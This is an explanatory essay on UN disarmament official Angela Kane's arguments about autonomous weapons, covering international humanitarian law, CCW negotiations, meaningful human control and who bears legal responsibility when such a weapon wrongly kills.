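# Angela Kane on human control and the legal and ethical limits of autonomous weapons

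## Background: the weapons, the law and Angela Kane's role

Angela Kane is a German diplomat who was the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs from 2012 to 2015. During her term, governments began to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Kane pressed for early international rules on them, both in office and afterwards. Diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners prefer "killer robots". Kane regretted the campaigners' phrase because she thought it unfair given the useful work robots do. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2018 lecture in New York, she proposed "fully autonomous weapons" instead or, less seriously, "Fully Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" (FLAWS).

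### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The pilot of a conventional armed drone may sit on another continent but still watches a screen and decides to fire, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, drew this distinction in 2013 as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings. In a statement that Wittes reprinted in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2013), he said that a drone has a "human in the loop", whereas an autonomous robot carries computers that decide whom to target.

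In the middle case, a person "on the loop" watches the weapon and can override it. Heyns, in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), doubted that the power to override is always meaningful. He argued that when a machine chooses a target in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor has no practical way to check, the human is in effect out of the loop.

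"Autonomous" also differs from "automatic", though people define the difference in different ways. According to Heyns, an automatic system works in a structured and predictable setting, as a household appliance does, while an autonomous one can cope with an open and changing setting but is less predictable itself. Kane instead said in *Killer-Roboter* (2018), a lecture in German, that people must program automatic weapons precisely beforehand, while autonomous weapons recognise their targets on their own.

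Neither line is sharp. Heyns listed several systems in service in 2013, including the American Phalanx gun, which detects, tracks and fires on missiles approaching a ship, and the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar transmitters and destroys them. Both seem to fit the words "select and engage targets without further human intervention", yet Heyns wrote that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Kane reported that states taking part in the 2016 Geneva talks also generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Whether that was true depends on how much autonomy a machine needs to count as one, and on whether a weapon aimed at missiles and radars belongs in the same class as one that selects people as targets.

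### The rules of war at stake

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought, including whom and what an attacker may strike. Most of the rules relevant here are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and they may not launch attacks that hit soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Under the rule of proportionality, the civilian harm an attacker foresees but does not intend must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Under the duty to take precautions in attack, planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one or the harm would be excessive.

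Article 36 of the Protocol also obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own weapons review and need not publish the outcome. Heyns described the process as "internal introspection, not external inspection". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it set up its own formal review procedure before the Protocol existed.

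The Martens clause is older and vaguer. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under it, people caught up in war keep the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, even where no treaty rule covers their case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful on its own or only helps them interpret other rules. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because no treaty mentions them by name.

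When someone breaks these rules, two kinds of responsibility can follow. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, whether or not anyone proves that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. Individuals can also be criminally responsible, but a prosecutor generally has to show that the accused meant to commit the crime or knew what would happen. A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. A state may therefore owe compensation for an unlawful strike even when no court could convict anyone. Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap and fear that such cases would become common. State responsibility is less controversial. Kane reported that the government experts who met in Geneva in 2017 had concluded that states remain responsible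 for deploying any weapons system in armed conflict.

### Heyns's two reports of 2013

On 9 April 2013, Heyns submitted the report that brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council (A/HRC/23/47). He did not claim that a machine could never obey IHL, and in some respects he expected machines to do better than soldiers. They would not kill out of panic or revenge. A robot unsure whether a stranger was a fighter could also move closer and hold its fire until someone shot at it, which would be hard to expect of a frightened person.

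Heyns doubted that robots could make the judgements the law requires. To apply the rule of distinction, a robot would have to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering. In a guerrilla war it would have to work out from people's behaviour who was taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality looked harder still, because the value of a target changes from moment to moment in a war and lawyers judge the decision by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. Heyns could not say whether programmers would ever turn such a standard into code.

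He concluded that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He placed a considerable burden of proof on those who wished to deploy the weapons.

Besides compliance, he worried that a government that risks none of its own soldiers might go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. He also raised the accountability gap and asked whether letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. If it is, he argued, no degree of technical competence could justify the weapons.

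Heyns therefore asked the Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium on "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of the weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. The list omits research, and elsewhere in the report Heyns acknowledged that the freedom of science weighs strongly against regulating it. His public statement of 30 May was less careful and called for a pause in "development and deployment". He also wanted a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields to propose a framework within a year.

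The Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013, the first time states had debated fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Twenty-four states took part, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British campaign organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban, and Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Only Britain rejected a moratorium, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Several delegations thought an arms control forum would suit the subject better.

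Heyns's other report of that year, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), went to the General Assembly in September as document A/68/382 and dealt with armed drones. He accepted that drones are not illegal weapons and are "here to stay". But he was troubled by how easily states used them to kill people on another country's territory, and by the broad legal justifications and secrecy that went with it. He mentioned autonomous weapons only in passing, noting that the broad agreement about the legality of drones did not extend to lethal autonomous robots and referring readers to his April report.

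Kane later confused the two reports. Her New York lecture of May 2018 opens with a correct, footnoted summary of the drone report, but presents it as the document that set off the debate on autonomous weapons. Six months later, in *Killer-Roboter*, she described a report on autonomous weapons but gave it the drone report's title. The drone report came too late to have started the debate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *UN's Angela Kane on killer robots*, traced her first public remarks on the subject to the Council debate of 30 May 2013 and noted an article of hers from that July, both before the drone report appeared in September. The drone report also contains very little about autonomous weapons. She may well have had both reports in mind, since the September one went to the Assembly, where she was then trying to get autonomous weapons onto the disarmament agenda.

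### Kane's career

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed Kane High Representative on 8 March 2012, after she had spent some 35 years at the United Nations, the last four running its management department. She held the post until May 2015, according to *Ms Angela Kane*, a profile by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy; Ban had announced on 24 March that she would step down. She advised the Secretary-General on arms control and ran the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. She could speak in public, bring people together and lobby governments, but she had no vote, and only states could open negotiations or adopt a treaty. Autonomous weapons were a small part of her work, which in 2013 also included leading the UN's investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in Syria. In October 2015 she became a Senior Fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research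 and training institute. From 2021 to 2022 she was the Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington security organisation, where she worked mainly on catastrophic biological risks. VCDNP's *Angela Kane* describes her as continuing at NTI as an adviser, but NTI's *Angela Kane* lists her as a former fellow and describes the advisory role in the past tense. Her term on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members come from technology companies, universities and civil society, began in October 2022, and she was not among the three directors whose departure the Partnership announced in August 2025.

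### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

As High Representative, Kane wanted to move autonomous weapons from the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, to its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. She raised the matter repeatedly with governments and at first found little support. "Maybe that was over-ambitious," she said of the attempt in her New York lecture. Sixteen countries spoke up in the First Committee, but they supported action in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). France, which then chaired the CCW, took up the subject. In November 2013 the member states agreed to begin talks, and in May 2014 they held a first, four-day informal meeting of experts.

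The CCW dates from 1980. Its framework treaty contains the general provisions, and five protocols contain the restrictions. The protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosives that remain after a war, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays. A state that joins the framework must accept at least two protocols and can choose which ones. This design suits a new kind of weapon because members can add a sixth protocol without changing the other five.

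CCW members take decisions by consensus, so any member can block a protocol, or even a mandate to negotiate one, by objecting. The same rule applies to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has handled autonomous weapons since 2017. Its mandate for 2018, printed in the group's report, required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

The General Assembly decides by majority or, on important questions, by two-thirds of those voting, so no state can block a resolution alone. But the losing side can stay out of whatever follows. A majority in the Assembly launched the negotiations that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Kane had that treaty in mind in May 2018, when she predicted that opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons would resist moving the issue to the Assembly because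 they would lose control of it. She thought the consensus rule had been part of the CCW's appeal from the start.

The choice of forum also narrowed the subject, because the CCW is a treaty about armed conflict. Heyns, writing for a human rights body, had also worried that governments might use such machines against demonstrators or domestic enemies. The law on killing is much stricter in those situations than in war.

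## 2013 to 2015: the case for early rules, human control and a ban

Jarmo Sareva delivered Kane's first public statement on autonomous weapons for her at the Human Rights Council debate of 30 May 2013. According to the extract in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013), she wanted "adequate human accountability at all times" and asked how anyone could maintain it once people no longer took part in the final decision, but she made no proposals. She made a fuller case in the Huffington Post on 15 July.

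### The July 2013 article

Kane's own argument in *Killer robots and the rule of law* was mostly about timing. She built the piece around Aesop's race between the tortoise and the hare. The tortoise stood for law and institutions, which change slowly, and the hare for the arms industry's technology. She mostly repeated Heyns on the dangers of the weapons themselves, and she warned that criminal cartels might get hold of them.

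Kane argued that governments can study a weapon and limit its risks before it fully exists, in reply to people who thought it premature to act because nobody had deployed autonomous weapons. She cited the ban on blinding lasers and the General Assembly's first resolution. That resolution, adopted in 1946, set up a commission to draft proposals for eliminating nuclear weapons, before any country had fully built them into its security policy. She added that a ban is far easier before a "military/industrial complex" grows up around making and selling the weapon.

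The nuclear example gives her argument little support. The United States had already dropped two atomic bombs when the Assembly acted, and no ban followed. Kane (2014) herself told an audience in Auckland, in *The New Zealand Lectures on Disarmament*, that no treaty had yet led to the physical destruction of a single nuclear weapon. An early start achieves little if the states that want the weapon refuse to give it up. The example does support her point about industry, since arsenals, laboratories and military doctrines were hard to dismantle once they existed.

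Kane's requests in 2013 were modest. She asked governments and civil society to examine the political, legal, technical and ethical questions, and asked states to show "utmost restraint and maximum transparency" in the meantime, including in development and testing. Unlike Heyns in his call for a moratorium, she did not fully list the activities that restraint should cover, so it would be hard to tell whether a state was complying. Transparency was the more concrete request, because states do not have to publish their weapons reviews.

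She also recommended the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov set out in 1942, as the outline of a code of conduct that would keep military robots within the laws of war. Asimov's laws suit that purpose poorly, because the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing, whereas the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants. Taken literally, the First Law would rule out lethal robots, and Kane was not yet asking for a ban on them. She probably meant only that the people who design and use such machines should put human safety first, since she wanted countries to build the code into "human intelligence" as well.

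Kane signed the article as High Representative, but its official standing is uncertain. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) left it out of *High Representative Statements (2013)*, which does include the May statement and an article she wrote for the Huffington Post in March.

### The blinding-laser precedent

The laser ban is the better of Kane's two examples. In 1995 the CCW's member states adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, which were then close to full-scale production. No state has used such a laser in armed conflict.

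In 1988 Sweden had proposed banning lasers as anti-personnel weapons altogether, first informally in Geneva and then at a UN special session in New York, but failed both times, according to a document in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The report on its 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries could keep the lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a paper written to persuade CCW delegates, credits this reasoning with helping to convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

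The proposal had also become much narrower by 1995. Armed forces could keep their laser rangefinders and sights, even if these blinded somebody by accident. They could also keep dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and often do the same military job as lasers that blind permanently. They could even use lasers that burn people to death, an oddity that *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, discusses. Other things changed between 1988 and 1995, so the narrower wording may not explain the success by itself, but governments knew exactly how little they were giving up.

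Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, argued that the laser ban is a poor guide to whether a ban on autonomous weapons would work. She combined her own history of weapons bans with a similar study by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, while the other conditions were irrelevant or inconclusive, or counted against it. Autonomous weapons can work where a soldier could not survive or react in time, and armed forces already use some of them. Violations would be hard to detect, partly because autonomy is hidden inside the machine and partly because nobody has settled which machines a ban would cover. Crootof thought the weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban, than with blinding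 lasers.

Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than blinding lasers would have, but thought this made a ban more urgent. It cited an open letter of July 2015 in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts predicted that the weapons would be cheap, spread widely and become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Crootof replied that the same differences from blinding lasers make governments less willing to sign a ban. Both can be right, because a ban can be more urgent and also harder to negotiate.

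Kane cited the laser ban in 2013 to answer people who thought it was too early to act. For that purpose one successful early ban is enough, because it shows that states can act before a weapon is in use. But it provides little evidence about whether they would ban a general capability with obvious military value. A ban on a smaller class of weapons would be closer to the laser case. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), for instance, deals only with weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Crootof preferred regulation to a ban, ideally through a new framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

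Kane's point about industry is also weaker when the technology has civilian buyers, because companies develop software that recognises objects and steers vehicles whether or not any army wants it. Human Rights Watch would have prohibited research only if the technology had no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or if the researchers explicitly intended it for them. That protects the makers of self-driving cars, but it also leaves a government free to develop most of what it would need for such weapons, up to the last stage of connecting the software to a weapon.

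### From restraint to a ban

Kane gave six lectures in New Zealand in April 2014 in her official capacity. In Auckland she stressed the "fundamental difference between eliminating and merely regulating something", and said the UN wanted to eliminate weapons of mass destruction but only to regulate conventional arms. On 8 April she told members of parliament that it was time to consider "norms for regulating" autonomous weapons, drones and cyberweapons.

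In Christchurch the next day, she said governments and campaigners were trying to ensure that development was "either prohibited outright or undertaken only with a set of norms" that allowed for monitoring and accountability. She did not say which of the two she preferred.

Arms Control Today interviewed Kane on 10 June and published the interview as *Disarmer in Chief* (2014). Asked whether she expected a complete ban or restrictions on use, she laughed and said that as a disarmament official she liked to ban everything. More seriously, she said governments had to examine the legal and moral implications before deciding, and should do so while the weapons were still in development, because after deployment "there's really no going back". She suggested that the General Assembly appoint a group of governmental experts, with scientists to advise it. She said she personally preferred the Assembly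 to the CCW because every UN member belongs to the Assembly.

On 2 July, again speaking officially, she addressed the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. In the passage quoted in Article 36's *Presentation to UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on disarmament* (2014), Kane reported a widespread view that "such weapons must be subject to meaningful human control", although exactly how anyone could use them in compliance with IHL "remains unresolved". The wording leaves room for a lawful use. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014), the board's members wanted the CCW talks to continue and thought that first steps such as definitions had to come before anything further. They did not recommend a ban, although a speaker for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had just asked them to support one.

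Eight weeks later Kane went much further. In an interview with the Telegraph, a British newspaper, published as *Killer robots a small step away and must be outlawed* (Farmer, 2014), she called for governments to be more open about their programmes. Of weapons launched without human intervention, which in her view dehumanise war, she said, "I think it should be outlawed". Farmer's phrase "pre-emptive ban" is a fair summary of her position. Kane also said she personally believed "there cannot be a weapon that can be fired without human intervention", and that there should never be one without clear accountability for whoever guides or launches it. She acknowledged that the decision lay with the states able to develop the weapons.

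Kane was speaking for herself in the interview, though Farmer gave her title. UNODA did not include it in its *High Representative Statements (2014)*. The UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific publicised the interview under the heading *High Representative Kane in Telegraph (UK) Article Calling for Pre-emptive Ban* (2014), but this did not make a ban UN policy.

Kane's public position hardened between April and August, but it is less clear whether she changed her mind. Her formal speeches stayed cautious throughout, and the stronger remarks came in interviews. She may have held the same view all along and voiced it only when she was not speaking for the organisation.

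### Meaningful human control

Somebody always launches a weapon or switches it on, so Kane's August remark leaves open how much more that person must do before the machine no longer counts as firing "without human intervention". Most of the diplomats who tried to answer this question in 2014 and 2015 used the phrase "meaningful human control".

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (Brehm, 2014) named ten states that had stressed the importance of such control at the Geneva meeting in May 2014. Britain was one of them, a year after it had rejected a moratorium. When the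 talks resumed in April 2015, a speaker for Human Rights Watch (2015) said that nearly two-thirds of governments' opening statements had referred to meaningful human control. Such wide agreement suggests that the phrase did not yet commit anyone to very much. The United States used a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Horowitz and Scharre tried to define the phrase by looking at how armed forces already use weapons. In their account, people must make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's designers must have tested it, and its operators must have trained with it, so that they can control it effectively. Brehm went further and wanted a person to decide on any use of force after careful consideration, and to control "every individual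 attack".

An operator would need to know what sets the weapon off and what else in the area might do the same. People and vehicles move, so this knowledge goes out of date and is useful only if the weapon stays within a limited area and stops after a limited time. A power to intervene would let the operator call off an attack when circumstances change, as the duty to take precautions requires. But intervening requires a working radio link, which an enemy may jam, and enough time to understand what the weapon is about to do.

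Control probably does not always require the power to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile to its target. Horowitz and Scharre still consider this meaningful human control.

They also found disagreement about the purpose of requiring human control. Some people regard it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law. Others want it as an additional rule, so that a weapon without human control would be illegal even if it met all the existing rules. Kane's July speech, in which she raised concerns about compliance with IHL, is compatible with either view. Her statement in August that there should never "ever" be such a weapon is closer to the second view, because it does not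 depend on how well the machine performs.

### Two hypothetical weapons

Suppose the crew of a warship expect a missile attack and switch on an automatic gun that fires at anything small and fast that heads straight for the ship and comes within two kilometres. The crew have been watching the sky on radar for hours, and they turn the gun off after ten minutes. Nobody approves the individual shots. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers two kilometres in under seven seconds, so an officer at the off switch can do little to stop any one shot. The crew's control comes from what they know about the airspace and from the short time and small area in which the gun operates. The main danger is that a friendly or civilian aircraft strays too close, and the crew can check for nearby aircraft before they switch the gun on.

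Now suppose an officer sends a drone to search 400 square kilometres of farmland for military vehicles. That is about thirty times the area the ship's gun covers. The drone is a loitering weapon, which circles until it finds something to hit. It can stay in the air for six hours, and its software recognises tanks and army trucks. The officer knows what kind of object it will attack but not which one, where or when. By the fifth hour, refugees may be walking along the road beside the trucks, or a tank's crew may have climbed out to surrender. The officer has to weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians at launch, when nobody can know either. Better recognition software would not solve this, since a drone can identify a tank correctly and still hit it when it is next to a school.

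Both machines are autonomous weapons under the usual definition, and the difference in control comes largely from how people use them. If the officer sent the same drone for twenty minutes over three square kilometres of desert where scouts had found only tanks, the officer would have nearly as much control as the ship's crew. If the drone instead sent back pictures and waited for a person to approve each strike, that person would be selecting the targets, and the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

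Critics of "meaningful human control" complain that the phrase does not settle such cases. Horowitz and Scharre feared it would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifted the argument to the word "meaningful". Kane had made much the same complaint in June 2014, when she asked, "Who determines what is meaningful or not?" Brehm's phrase "every individual attack" leaves open what counts as an attack. If each shot is an attack, the ship's gun fails the test, and a rule meant for future weapons would also rule out a kind of defence that navies have used for decades. If the attack is the act of switching on or launching the weapon, the loitering drone might pass as well, because an officer decided to launch it.

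Brehm proposed starting with weapons that people already accept, such as certain missiles and munitions that find their targets with sensors, and working out what limits of time, place, context and effect make them acceptable. Control could then mean different things for different weapons. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea might need only a well-informed crew and an off switch, while a weapon that seeks out vehicles near villages might need a person to approve every target. This approach would allow the ship's gun and give negotiators specific limits to write into a treaty, such as a maximum area or flight time for a particular kind of target.

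Taking the standard from existing practice is a problem because autonomous weapons will look more normal as armed forces deploy more of them. Brehm's own examples include "certain" mines, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim. A flexible standard would also leave each government to judge its own weapons unless states agreed on the limits beforehand, and in 2015 they were far from agreeing. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, observed that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of war, and that people therefore often conflated legal, ethical and political arguments.

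## 2016 to 2020: who answers for a machine's attack, and whether it may decide to kill

In December 2016, about a year and a half after leaving office, Kane wrote a short essay for the Cipher Brief, which PassBlue republished as *Autonomous Weapons*. She asked "Who has the accountability?" when weapons plan and carry out attacks by themselves, and named four candidates: the robot, its manufacturer, the developer of the technology and the officer overseeing it. She returned to the question in October 2020, in an online seminar at the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. She asked whether the machine, the manufacturer or the owner could be responsible for violations of IHL, according to VCDNP's *Angela Kane on AI* (2020).

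Kane left the question open both times and offered no theory of liability. She came closest to an answer in 2014, when she said that accountability had to be clear for whoever guides or launches the weapon. Neither of her lists includes the state, unless she meant it by "owner", although a state is easier to hold responsible than any of the others. Lawyers have examined more thoroughly who could be held responsible.

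### The drone hits an ambulance

An officer sends the loitering drone from the earlier example to search 400 square kilometres of farmland for tanks and army trucks. In the fifth hour, its software misidentifies a clearly marked ambulance as an army truck, and the drone destroys it, killing the driver and two patients. Intentionally attacking such an ambulance is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

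Putting the drone on trial would be useless because, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a machine cannot form an intention or experience punishment, and international courts generally try only human beings.

The officer who launched the drone meant to hit army trucks. Suppose the officer knew that ambulances were using the same road and that the software could not tell them from trucks. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, regard a similar case as clearly a war crime, an indiscriminate attack, and would also convict a superior who ordered it. If instead the drone had passed its tests and nobody had reported ambulances in the area, the officer would have neither intended nor foreseen the deaths. Human Rights Watch concluded that a criminal court could not convict in such a case.

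The hard case lies between these two. Perhaps the manual warned that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one, and the officer launched anyway. Under the Rome Statute, a person must generally mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and knowing of a one-in-200 risk probably doesn't meet that standard. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases of attacks on civilians, so it might have convicted the same officer.

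The officer's commander, who did not order this particular flight, could be guilty only of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Human Rights Watch found several obstacles to such a conviction. Because the drone has no guilty mind, it cannot commit a crime, so strictly there is no subordinate's crime to prevent. The commander may also have had no warning, or may have been unable to stop the drone because the radio link failed or the attack happened too fast, and punishing the drone afterwards would serve no purpose.

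Lack of warning is the most serious of these obstacles. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) rejects the idea that a commander who has read the drone's specifications "should have known" what it would do, because a system working at machine speed may give no sign of trouble before the harm occurs. Human Rights Watch concluded that until something alerts the commander, the weapon could go on making unlawful attacks without anyone having a duty to stop it. By contrast, a court can at least convict a soldier who commits a crime.

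Once a drone has attacked an ambulance, its commander has been warned, at least about that drone. Human Rights Watch asked whether the warning would also apply to other drones of the same model. It probably should, because copies of the same software, unlike two soldiers from the same unit, are likely to repeat a mistake under the same conditions.

The developer and the manufacturer are even less likely to face a criminal court. Schmitt and Thurnher called it "spurious" to suggest that designers risk prosecution for war crimes, unless they designed the system to commit them. A victim's family could sue instead, and proving carelessness may be enough. Human Rights Watch examined American law and thought families would nearly always lose, even though that law is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. The government is immune from claims about combat. Its contractors share that immunity, and have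 a further defence if they built the weapon to precise specifications approved by the government and did not hide any dangers they knew about.

American courts applied these rules after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. The passengers' heirs could not recover damages from the United States, and the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon was also immune. Even without immunity, the ambulance driver's family would have to prove that the drone was defective. A civilian's death would not prove a defect, because the laws of war tolerate some incidental civilian deaths. The government would also probably treat the software as a state secret.

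The state has a harder time avoiding responsibility. The officer belongs to its armed forces, so the decision to launch is legally the state's own act, whether or not anyone controlled what the drone did next. Human Rights Watch conceded that state responsibility is relatively easy to assign, and Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argued that military AI raises no unique issues for it.

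A state owes reparation only if it broke a rule. If its officer did everything feasible to verify the target and the mistake was reasonable, the government can argue that there was no violation, and any money it pays is then a gesture of goodwill. A government may also hold all the evidence of its own responsibility, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that it may show its public none of it. *Accountability*, a book chapter on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law, denies that there is an accountability gap but doubts that state responsibility is enough to restrain violations. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats state and individual responsibility as complementary.

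### How much of a gap is left

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that a human always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it, so even if no human controls a particular attack, that does not mean that nobody is responsible for it. That is correct, but in all their examples somebody knew that the weapon would be, or had been, used unlawfully. The ambulance case is difficult because everyone may have acted in good faith.

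The law professor Kevin Jon Heller has a better answer for that case. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) summarises his argument that soldiers who kill the wrong people by honest mistake also go unpunished, so an accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. No court would have convicted a pilot who mistook the ambulance for a truck in good faith, either.

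Heller's comparison shows that unpunished accidents are not new, and that the size of the gap is a poor measure of harm. Some killings by soldiers in war are deliberate crimes, for which courts can punish someone. Machines that replaced those soldiers would have no criminal motives of their own, so accidents would make up more of the remaining unlawful deaths, and a larger share of deaths could go unpunished even if the total fell.

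Bo agrees that a gap already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She also thinks comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading, because armed forces use people and software together and their mistakes combine. In the ambulance case, the people who labelled the training images may have included few ambulances from that country, a tester may have tried the software only in clear weather, and a staff officer may have extended the flight from two hours to six. None of them did anything criminal. Bo wants lawyers to rethink criminal responsibility to account for such combinations of mistakes, without simply shifting the blame to whoever is nearest. *Warfare* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. The person who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but it may be unfair to blame that person for its unpredictable behaviour.

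In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges adapt existing law. They write mainly about software that recommends targets to people, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza, but their proposals could apply to the drone too. Courts would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" and could hold developers and procurement officers, as well as military commanders, responsible for it as commanders. Courts could also convict people as accessories for knowingly relying on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely.

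The first proposal removes the objection that a drone cannot commit a crime, but a commander who had no warning would still have a defence. The second would help with the officer who accepted an error rate of one in 200. It might also apply to almost everyone who uses a weapon, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, so judges would have to decide how much added risk is criminal. Defendants would object that the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, though lawyers could dispute whether that ban covers forms of responsibility.

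Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which nobody would have to prove fault. Human Rights Watch considered a civil version, a fund like those that compensate people injured by vaccines. Such a fund would help the ambulance driver's family, but the group objected that compensation would condemn nobody and do little to deter the next attack. Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would also hold states responsible instead of individuals.

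In her 2020 talk Kane also stressed the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires, which take place before any attack. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, reviewers examine the weapon's intended use and ask, for instance, whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack, so the drone could pass its review and still destroy the ambulance. But a good review would make it easier to assign blame afterwards. If the reviewers recorded how often the software confused ambulances with trucks, and passed the figure on, no commander could later claim to have had no warning.

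Human Rights Watch also wanted reviewers to apply the Martens clause, with its appeal to public conscience. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that so much treaty law now covers weapons that the clause would rarely decide a case. Kane cited a survey in which 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons. The survey gives some idea of public opinion, but governments have never agreed how much opposition would make a weapon unlawful.

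### Fewer errors

Kane would object to machines deciding to kill even if someone were fully accountable for their attacks. In 2014 she told Farmer that launching weapons without human intervention leads to "a faceless war". The phrase fits piloted drones almost as well, and Kane made a similar complaint about them in a 2020 interview, Goethe-Institut's *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, saying that war no longer sets one person against another because "it is done electronically".

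In her 2016 essay, Kane reported "broad agreement" that decisions over life and death "should under no circumstance be deferred to machines", and called this her most important point. The agreement cannot have been very deep, since she added that governments had not even settled on elements of a definition. The principle has lasted, though. In August 2026 an official from Kane's old office said that the decision to take a life must "forever remain with the human being" (The Irish Times, 2026).

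Yet in the same essay Kane conceded that people make mistakes through stress and inattention, and that military AI might reduce them. She called this argument "hard to refute". In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow sets out a fuller version from Ronald Arkin, who has helped develop such weapons. Like Heyns, Arkin credits robots with calm and a readiness to take risks, and he also expects them to have better sensors and to combine information quickly from more sources. He compares robots with real soldiers, so they could be an improvement without being perfect.

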